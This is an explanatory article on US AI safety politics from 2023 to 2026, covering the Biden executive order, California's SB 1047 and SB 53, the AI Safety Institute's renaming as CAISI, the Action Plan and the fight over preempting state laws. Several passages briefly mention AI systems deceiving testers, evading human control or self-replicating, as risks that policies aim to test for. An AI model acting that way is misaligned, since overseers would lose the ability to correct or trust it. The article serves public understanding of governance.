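# The political fortunes of the AI safety movement in the United States after 2024

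## The AI safety movement and its standing at the end of 2024

The AI safety movement is a loose alliance of researchers, nonprofit groups, donors and AI company staff who press governments to test, limit or slow the most capable AI systems because they believe these systems could do severe harm. The movement got the White House's attention in 2023 but was already losing influence in Washington by the middle of 2024. The second Trump administration, in office since January 2025, at first put speed and innovation ahead of other goals. AI safety became a national political issue again in 2026, but Congress had passed no binding safety law by early December.

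The movement's membership is hard to define, partly because some of the people who warn about AI also build it. The best-known nonprofits are the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all employ safety researchers, and the heads of all three companies have signed one of the movement's warnings. Much of the movement's money has come from a few technology entrepreneurs, chiefly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who gave through the foundation Open Philanthropy, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

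Some of the feared harms involve misuse, such as a person using an AI system to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Others involve loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The greatest worry about loss of control concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. For now, the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Proposed remedies apply to either development (building a more capable model) or deployment (putting a model to use, inside a company or in public). A pause in training limits development. Pre-release testing for dangerous abilities or behaviour is usually a check on deployment.

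Work on bias and consumer harm starts with systems already screening job applicants or setting insurance prices, and much of it applies civil rights and consumer law to them. The two agendas overlap in places, as in an October 2023 joint letter from the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice on both present harms and emerging threats. But the agendas have different priorities. *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), the Future of Life Institute's recommendations to Congress, puts its chapters on testing advanced systems and on liability first, and those on deepfakes and watermarking last.

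### The rise in 2023

The movement entered national politics with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. It called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. It also called for a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits and liability for harm caused by AI. The letter drew 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No pause followed, but most of the other proposals appeared in later bills and orders.

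A one-sentence statement published two months later ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement proposed no policy, which helps to explain why such a broad group signed it. The Los Angeles Times asked in its headline for *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the statement was a marketing ploy. A harsher version of the charge was regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape rules to their own advantage.

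Governments responded that autumn. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. On 1 and 2 November, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or problems of control, and they promised shared research and further summits. The declaration was not binding, but in it governments formally recognized a risk that many politicians would have dismissed a year earlier.

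### How the Biden order worked

The order's safety provisions rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. They applied to dual-use foundation models, which the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines as large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. These tasks include helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The definition covers such models even if their developers have added safeguards against misuse.

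Nobody can measure dangers like these in a model that does not exist yet, so the order used computing power as a proxy. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other criteria, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (elementary calculations), or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that was housed in one data centre, connected by a fast network and theoretically capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical peak, would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of peak and take longer.

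A company above the threshold had to tell the government what training it was doing and planning, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how it protected them from theft. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour. Until the government issued guidance on such testing, these were any results the company already had on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real events, and self-replication.

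These reporting rules gave officials no power to halt a training run or block a release. After the 2024 election, Air Street Press, the publication of an AI investment firm, judged that Republicans had little to dismantle, since the order mostly required notification and affected only a handful of labs. That seems right about the burden on industry, but it understates what the government stood to gain, which was a legal right to know what the leading labs were building. That right depended on an executive order, which Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

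The most lasting measure to accompany the order was the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The administration announced it during the Bletchley summit. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) describes its job as developing standards and evaluating the most advanced models. It could not compel companies to cooperate and relied on voluntary agreements. Its main success in its first year was getting Anthropic and OpenAI to agree to give it access to major new models before and after release, as recorded in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (August 2024). Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) pointed out that the agreements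 were not legally binding, but they outlived the order. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) found both partnerships still running, on renegotiated terms, in May 2026.

### California's SB 1047

The movement's serious attempt at a statute was SB 1047, a California bill that Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations, a figure borrowed from federal policy, and more than $100 million worth of computing power. It also covered developers who spent over $10 million adapting such a model, using computing power above a lower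 threshold.

The bill addressed "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be crimes if a person did them; and other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

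Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model or use it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

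The bill's enforcement provisions went well beyond the Biden order. The attorney general could have sued developers, and if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model just over the bill's cost threshold, that meant about $10 million and $30 million, on top of any damages. The bill would also have given legal protection to employees who reported dangers. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the computing thresholds.

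Hinton, Bengio and the Center for AI Safety backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and Musk did too. Wiener presented it as a modest step, calling it in ASIS's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* a commonsense way to codify promises that the big AI companies had already made. Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts* says that large technology firms either opposed the bill or lobbied hard to weaken it, and takes this as evidence against the regulatory capture theory, since the bill would have hurt the firms' open-source competitors. This counts against the crude form of the theory, but large firms may still like rules they already meet and dislike rules with penalties attached. Opposition extended beyond technology firms to the state chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), which said the bill would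 have stifled innovation and put California's position as an AI hub at risk.

Both houses passed it in late August, the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the tally in Wikipedia's article on the act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted the movement's premise, writing that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He objected to the bill's design. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not it was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive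 data.

The first complaint has some merit. The bill let a state agency revise the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million floor would have stayed, so a cheap model trained on biological data would have been exempt however dangerous it was. Biden's order had covered such models by setting a lower computing threshold for them. The second complaint is weaker. A model that can guide a user through making a pathogen is dangerous in any setting, and sorting systems by where they are deployed would miss the harms that the bill was written to prevent. The two objections also conflict, since the first implies that the bill should have covered more models and the second that it should have covered fewer.

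On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted leading experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. In 2024, though, the movement got its bill through both chambers of the legislature in the industry's home state but failed to get it enacted.

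### Losing ground before the election

The movement's standing in Washington had begun to fall earlier. Over 2023 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, led by the Democratic majority leader Chuck Schumer, held nine forums with more than 150 experts, including one on guarding against AI risks. The firmest figure in the roadmap that the group's four senators published in May 2024 was for investment, at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence. The senators also supported funding for the AI Safety Institute. According to a summary by Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024), *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, they suggested that committees define artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people across most tasks, estimate its likelihood and risks, and then develop a policy. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* described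 the roadmap as making "minimal calls for explicit guardrails".

The economist Tyler Cowen took the roadmap as a sign that the AI safety movement was dead. In a Bloomberg column, which he excerpted on his blog Marginal Revolution as *The death of the AI safety movement*, he argued that the movement had probably peaked with the pause letter of March 2023. He thought lawmakers had decided they would rather live with the risks of American AI than face Chinese AI without a counterweight, and that competition among the labs was speeding up anyway. He saw the many state bills, including California's, as the biggest remaining obstacle, and he expected them to end in federal consolidation. Preemption, the strongest form of consolidation, in which federal law overrides state law, became one of the main political fights of the next two years.

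Cowen was right about Congress, but his claim that the movement peaked with the pause letter is harder to defend. Biden's executive order, the Bletchley declaration and the AI Safety Institute all came after the letter, and SB 1047 passed the California legislature three months after his column.

Lobbying helped turn Congress against strict AI safety rules. Politico described a loosely coordinated campaign in 2024, led by IBM and Meta and joined by the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Its message was that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had been "freaked out" by frontier models in 2023. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he wanted to know what specific threat or harm a law would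 stop. His Republican counterpart, Jay Obernolte, called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path".

Lieu's question was fair, and in 2024 the movement could answer it mostly with forecasts. Air Street Press made the same point from the investors' side, writing that AI's contribution to biological risk was still more hypothetical than real and that AI agents were too brittle for sophisticated crime. Those technical judgments soon became outdated. Air Street also offered a kinder explanation for why the debate had cooled, which was that the movement had already got much of what it wanted, including government testing of the top labs' models.

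Meanwhile the Biden order had become a partisan target. Trump promised to cancel it at an Iowa rally in December 2023 (The Washington Times, 2024). In July 2024 the Republican Party committed to repeal in its platform, accusing the order of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology (Fortune, 2024). The second charge fits the order's sections on equity and civil rights far better than its reporting rules for giant models, but repeal would remove both.

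By the end of 2024, the movement had some of the world's most cited computer scientists on its side, allies inside the leading labs, wealthy donors and a federal testing body that the companies were willing to work with. But it had no federal statute, and its gains in Washington rested on an executive order that the next president had promised to revoke and on agreements that either side could abandon.

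The movement also lacked organised voters. The Center for AI Safety had cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, but Fortune noted in July 2024 that AI had not become a top concern for voters. The big AI-focused super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, did not appear until 2025. Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, titled its response to Newsom's veto *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). Even if support was that broad, Newsom had little reason to expect voters to punish him for the veto.

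## The turn to speed in the executive branch in 2025

Donald Trump removed the compulsory part of federal AI safety policy on the day he returned to office. Over the next six months, his administration issued a replacement order, urged foreign governments to regulate less, prepared layoffs at the agency that housed the AI Safety Institute, renamed the institute, and in July published a plan for winning the AI race. These later changes went less far than many people expected. Most of the government's testing and research survived, though officials tended to defend it on national security grounds and to avoid the word "safety".

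### The January orders and David Sacks

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) rescinded Biden's AI order along with many of his other orders and memoranda. It begins by attacking diversity programmes and border policy. Trump put the total number of rescissions at 78 in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

In December, Trump called Biden's AI order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order about state laws. That description is hard to reconcile with the light reporting rules in Biden's order. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, made the complaint more carefully, saying that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". On this view, the reporting rules mattered less than the licences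 or bans that might have followed.

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a two-page replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. They were also to review all agency actions taken under the Biden order and identify any that might obstruct the new policy. Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and grant every available exemption until they could. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. The word "safe" appears only once, in the title of the Biden order.

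Three officials led both the plan and the review: David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump had named to the new White House post of Special Advisor for AI and Crypto; Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; and the national security adviser. People in Washington called Sacks the AI czar, though the job had less formal power than that title suggests. Agency heads made the actual changes, but the review gave Sacks a say in what happened to every measure that had grown out of the Biden order. He later signed the Action Plan with Kratsios and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also serving as national security adviser.

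The revocation did not abolish the AI Safety Institute, as Meyer noted in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025). The institute became the main thing safety groups tried to defend that winter.

### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice President JD Vance explained the turn on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago".

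Vance's main economic argument was that excessive regulation could kill an industry "just as it's taking off". A small firm facing a complicated law must pay lawyers it can barely afford, risk a large fine, or stay out of the market. He cited the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which he said had led some companies to block European users. He credited America's open regulatory environment with drawing investment, and predicted that over half of an estimated $700 billion of AI spending in 2028 would go to the United States. He said AI could bring an industrial revolution comparable to the one the steam engine brought, but only if regulation did not deter innovators from taking risks.

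Vance's argument about incumbents also rests on compliance costs. If these weigh more heavily on small firms, a large firm can gain from a rule that it also has to obey. Vance said that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those who already had an advantage in the market. He argued that when such a company asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Critics had made the same charge of regulatory capture against the 2023 extinction statement.

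Both effects are real, but they are a poor guide to the effects of the movement's main proposals. The GDPR applies to firms of almost any size. Biden's reporting duty and California's SB 1047 had thresholds of computing power or cost that no graduate student and very few start-ups could reach, so Vance's promise not to "snuff out the startups and the grad students" had little to do with them. Smaller firms can still be affected indirectly, since a rule on a large developer can change what it lets them build with its models.

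The capture argument concerns companies' motives, and is already hard to reconcile with the industry's resistance to SB 1047. If Anthropic or OpenAI would gain from a testing rule, officials have a reason to examine the rule closely, but they still have to decide whether the tests would catch a dangerous model. Large companies can also profit from deregulation. By late April, Axios expected the coming action plan to heavily favour big AI companies on model deployment, copyright and export controls.

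Much of the speech was about censorship. Vance attacked the European Union's rules on online misinformation and mocked AI image generators that had shown George Washington as black. Those complaints are about what models and platforms let people say or see, which is a separate issue from whether a model can help someone build a weapon. But many Republicans had come to associate the word "safety" with such complaints, and later statements by the administration also mixed the two issues.

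Vance left some room for safety concerns. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and said near the end of the speech that his argument did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window, but focus matters". He closed by comparing AI to a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, a weapon dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool of liberty in the right ones. The comparison fits misuse but leaves out loss of control, because a sabre cannot act on its own.

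The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift over the future of AI. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised Vance's speech as a "full-throated rejection" of precautionary regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration on responsible AI development. Days later, as Meyer reported, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and removed bias and disinformation from the institute's agenda.

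### The layoffs at NIST

On 19 February Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all probationary employees at NIST, the institute's parent agency, expected to lose their jobs imminently, and that the institute would be "gutted". Probationary employees are in a trial period, typically their first year, when the government can dismiss them most easily. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because the institute was so new. Meyer put the planned cuts at up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts were part of a government-wide campaign by DOGE, the cost-cutting team under Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks before, and NIST's director had left at the start of the year.

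The groups that protested chose arguments the new administration might accept. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a safety group, told Meyer that the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks, for trivial savings. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said that closing the institute would not make American companies more competitive. Axios (2025) quoted a former senior Commerce Department official who warned that the government would lose track of what the most powerful models could do.

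AI safety advocates had some reason to hope they would be heard. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing and said he wanted light-touch standards that the rest of the world would follow. Green-Lowe urged him to explain publicly how he would protect the scientists' work.

On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about a seventh of the number in the earlier reports. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the offices that handed out semiconductor subsidies under the CHIPS Act, and none were technical staff. Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025) reported that industry associations objected even to these cuts, so the safety groups were not alone in valuing the agency. The dismissals did not amount to the destruction of a testing body, though the figures exclude people who left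 by choice, as Kelly had.

NIST's new agreement for outside scientists working with the institute probably affected the institute's agenda more. *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a Wired report reposted by the EMEA Tribune, found that the agreement no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of them. NIST instead asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias", and justified this with the January order's language about human flourishing and economic competitiveness. It also dropped the development of tools for tracing the origin of content and labelling synthetic material.

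### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In early June Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, mixes the same themes as the Paris speech. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been disguised as national security, and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, and its standards and agreements stayed voluntary.

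The duties listed below the quotation are much closer to the AI Safety Institute's old ones. CAISI would be the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It would make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and help write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems. Lutnick also added new duties: comparing American models with those of adversaries, searching foreign systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour, and representing the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

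The evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Testers can show whether a model finds software flaws or gives useful help with a pathogen. Loss of control is much harder to demonstrate before it happens, and Lutnick did not mention it. Under this wording, CAISI could still study early signs of loss of control, such as a model deceiving its testers, but such work was not a stated priority.

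Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited bipartisan support for it. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, thought the new name marked a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition. CAISI's list of duties supports MacKenzie's view as far as testing is concerned. Carvao's view is more convincing about the agency's purpose, because Lutnick told CAISI to "evaluate and enhance" American AI. An agency with both jobs has a reason to be lenient with the products it tests, and it depends on the companies' goodwill for access to them.

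### The AI Action Plan

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio published the Action Plan on 23 July, a day after the deadline set in January. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* counts more than 90 policy goals in it, under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Each pillar has short chapters that open with a diagnosis and then list recommended actions, usually naming a lead agency. The executive branch could take nearly all of these actions without Congress. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan, writes in his essay *America's AI Action Plan* that the aim was to lay a foundation with the tools the government already had. Relying on executive action allowed a quick start, but a later president could undo much of the result as easily as Trump had undone the Biden order.

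The White House saw slow adoption, especially in large organisations and in fields such as healthcare, as the main obstacle to AI's full potential. The plan therefore proposes regulatory sandboxes, supervised schemes in which companies can deploy and test AI tools quickly if they share their data and results. Agencies would give frontier language models to every federal employee whose work could benefit. The Pentagon would choose tasks to automate and switch to the AI version permanently "as quickly as practicable". The budget office would look for rules to repeal, and the Federal Trade Commission would review investigations from the Biden years for legal theories that unduly burden AI. Agencies that fund AI work would also consider a state's AI laws when allocating money, an early move in the fight over preemption.

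Some of what the safety movement wanted would have served the plan's goal of faster adoption. The White House lists distrust of the technology and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards" among the causes of slow adoption. A hospital that holds back for those reasons would probably adopt AI sooner if someone credible had tested it.

The plan's slogan for construction is "Build, Baby, Build!" It would create new exclusions under the National Environmental Policy Act so that routine data centre projects could skip detailed environmental review. It would also admit all eligible data centres to FAST-41, a federal process that coordinates permits for large projects, and explore a nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act. The plan would make federal land available for data centres and their power plants. Grid operators would keep existing power stations open and connect reliable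 new sources faster, including nuclear and geothermal plants. These measures would give companies the means to train much larger models, though they do not conflict directly with testing them.

The safety measures are more substantial than the Paris speech suggested. One chapter says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It calls for a programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to study interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs), control (keeping a system in check even if it misbehaves) and robustness against inputs designed to make it fail. The stated reason is that the military cannot rely on systems whose behaviour it cannot predict, but researchers worried about loss of control want much the same research.

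CAISI would work with developers to test frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosives risks. The White House argues that because American models lead the field, foreign adversaries will soon have models with similar dangers. Other chapters propose testbeds, evaluation guidelines for agencies, meetings of evaluators at least twice a year, and the recruitment of leading AI researchers into government.

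The toughest proposal concerns synthetic DNA, which laboratories can order from commercial suppliers and a malicious customer might use to make a pathogen. The Biden order had already made buying from suppliers that screen their orders a condition of federal research funding. The Action Plan would require federally funded institutions to use suppliers that check both the sequences and the customers, and would back this requirement with enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

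The plan places no comparable requirements on AI developers. It would not require them to file reports or test their models, or give any official the power to delay a release. The plan encourages open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and leaves the decision to release them "fundamentally up to the developer". This matters for safety because a company cannot recall a model once others have copied it.

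Safety-minded groups still liked much of the plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation found six areas in which it would increase oversight and reduce risk, but warned that penalising states for their AI laws, and letting agencies buy only "objective" language models, could deepen partisan divisions. The Federation of American Scientists recognised ideas like its own in the proposals on interpretability, control and evaluation. One of the sharper complaints came from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) praised the plan's ambition but listed interpretability among the high-stakes gaps that might need more federal involvement, even though the plan has a chapter on the subject.

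### What survived

At the end of April, Axios declared in a review of Trump's first 100 days that the focus on AI safety was "all but dead in D.C." The table compares that verdict with the main functions the administration inherited.

| Inherited function | What happened in 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies' duty to report large training runs and red-team results | Trump revoked the order behind it and did not replace the duty | Abolished |
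| AI Safety Institute | Became CAISI, still inside NIST | Renamed |
| Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Continued, still voluntary | Kept |
| Evaluation of cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Lutnick made it a core task of CAISI; the Action Plan repeated it | Kept |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | The Action Plan proposed stronger enforcement | Kept |
| Work on bias, misinformation and the labelling of AI content | NIST cut it from partner agreements; the Action Plan proposed deletions from NIST's risk guidance | Weakened |
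| Rules on federal agencies' own use of AI | The budget office replaced them with lighter ones | Weakened |
| International cooperation on safety | The United States rejected the Paris declaration; CAISI gained the task of opposing foreign rules | Weakened |

For the items that rest on the Action Plan, "kept" means only that the plan recommended them, which doesn't guarantee that they will be funded or finished. Even so, the verdict was wrong about the government's testing work. Axios counted the institute as gutted, although it had itself reported in March that NIST's dismissals included no technical staff. Some of the work later became more visible. In 2026 NIST renamed the institute's consortium of outside partners and gave it what The National (2026) described as a focus on innovation and adoption, but NIST also restarted the consortium's task group on chemical and biological security.

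The description "all but dead" was close to the truth about the movement's political influence. The reporting duty was the only function in the table that compelled AI companies to do anything, and Trump abolished it on his first day. The functions that lasted had a national security rationale and depended on the companies' consent. However, the government still had a working test centre when it turned to pre-release testing in 2026.

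## The fight over whether states may regulate AI

Three weeks before the White House published the Action Plan, the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban would have blocked the frontier-model laws that California and New York adopted later that year. Supporters of preemption then tried a defence bill, an executive order and the courts before returning to Congress. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law overriding the states, and supporters of preemption were offering the safety movement far more in exchange than they had in 2025.

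### The ten-year moratorium

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute first proposed a moratorium on state AI rules in 2024, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Brett Guthrie, chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, said in Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025) that Jay Obernolte was "instrumental" in drafting the text. Obernolte, a California Republican, had called licences for frontier AI the wrong path. The committee approved the moratorium on 13 May 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending package.

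The proposed moratorium, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws, but the laws would have had no effect. The House exempted laws that carried criminal penalties and then passed the whole package by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

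The words "automated decision systems" covered far more than frontier models. Senator Maria Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* listed protections the moratorium would block, including Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, limits on how state agencies use AI, and the right of consumers in 17 states to opt out of automated profiling. Cantwell was the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and a leading opponent of the moratorium, so her reading was broad. Obernolte told Privacy Daily that states could still enforce traditional consumer protection law. The two positions are compatible, because a state could have sued an AI company for fraud under a general statute but not under most statutes written for AI.

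Congress had no federal standard ready to replace the state laws that the moratorium would have frozen. Obernolte told NOTUS that he hoped for one in "months, not years" (*House Republicans Want to Block States From Regulating AI*). He later called the moratorium "a messaging amendment" that he had never expected to leave committee, and said he was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House (Route Fifty, *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says*, 2026). It was nonetheless the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it from the White House.

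Senate rules forced Republicans to rewrite the ban. They were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass by a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule excludes provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal broadband grants, and the Senate parliamentarian accepted it. Accounts differed on how much money a state could lose by defying the ban. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) says the later version applied only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new funds. Cantwell put the sum at $42 billion, roughly the size of the whole broadband programme. If the smaller figure was right, a large state could have kept its AI laws without losing much money.

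### How the Republican coalition split

Most of the Senate's 47 Democrats opposed the ban, so only a handful of the 53 Republicans had to join them to defeat it, as The Texas Tribune (2025) pointed out days before the vote. Josh Hawley of Missouri had opposed it from the start. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a populist congresswoman from Georgia, said she had voted for the package without knowing that the ban was in it. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general from both parties and the conservative Heritage Foundation also objected.

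Some senators opposed the ban on state AI regulation because they thought their states already had valuable AI laws or worried about losing popular internet grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). The Texas state senator Angela Paxton had just helped pass a law protecting children from AI-related harm and did not want it undone, she said in Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Many populists distrusted the technology companies because of how social media firms had handled speech during the pandemic. The conservative activist Mike Davis attacked the ban on Steve Bannon's podcast as an "AI amnesty". Supporters replied that a patchwork of state rules would help China, and Cruz said after his defeat that Beijing would be pleased.

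Over the last weekend in June, Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws, such as those on child sexual abuse material and the unauthorised use of a person's likeness. Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office, and she withdrew from the deal on the evening of 30 June, saying the language still did not protect the people it needed to. A few hours later, Blackburn and Cantwell offered an amendment to strike the ban. It passed 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

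The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to remove the provision. In *AI #123*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz plausibly suggests that support for the provision collapsed once the amendment to remove it clearly had a majority, and that Republican leaders then preferred a near-unanimous vote to a public record of their split. The provision had come fairly close to passing only days before.

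Safety groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation had campaigned against the ban, but the Republicans who opposed it were motivated more by child protection, states' rights and anger at large technology companies than by fear of losing control of AI. Greene came closest to the movement's argument when she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. The movement had found allies who could beat the industry in the Senate, but few of them had endorsed its main proposals.

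### California's SB 53

Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. After the veto, he had enlisted experts, whose report stressed transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report cleared the way for Scott Wiener to pursue SB 53. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

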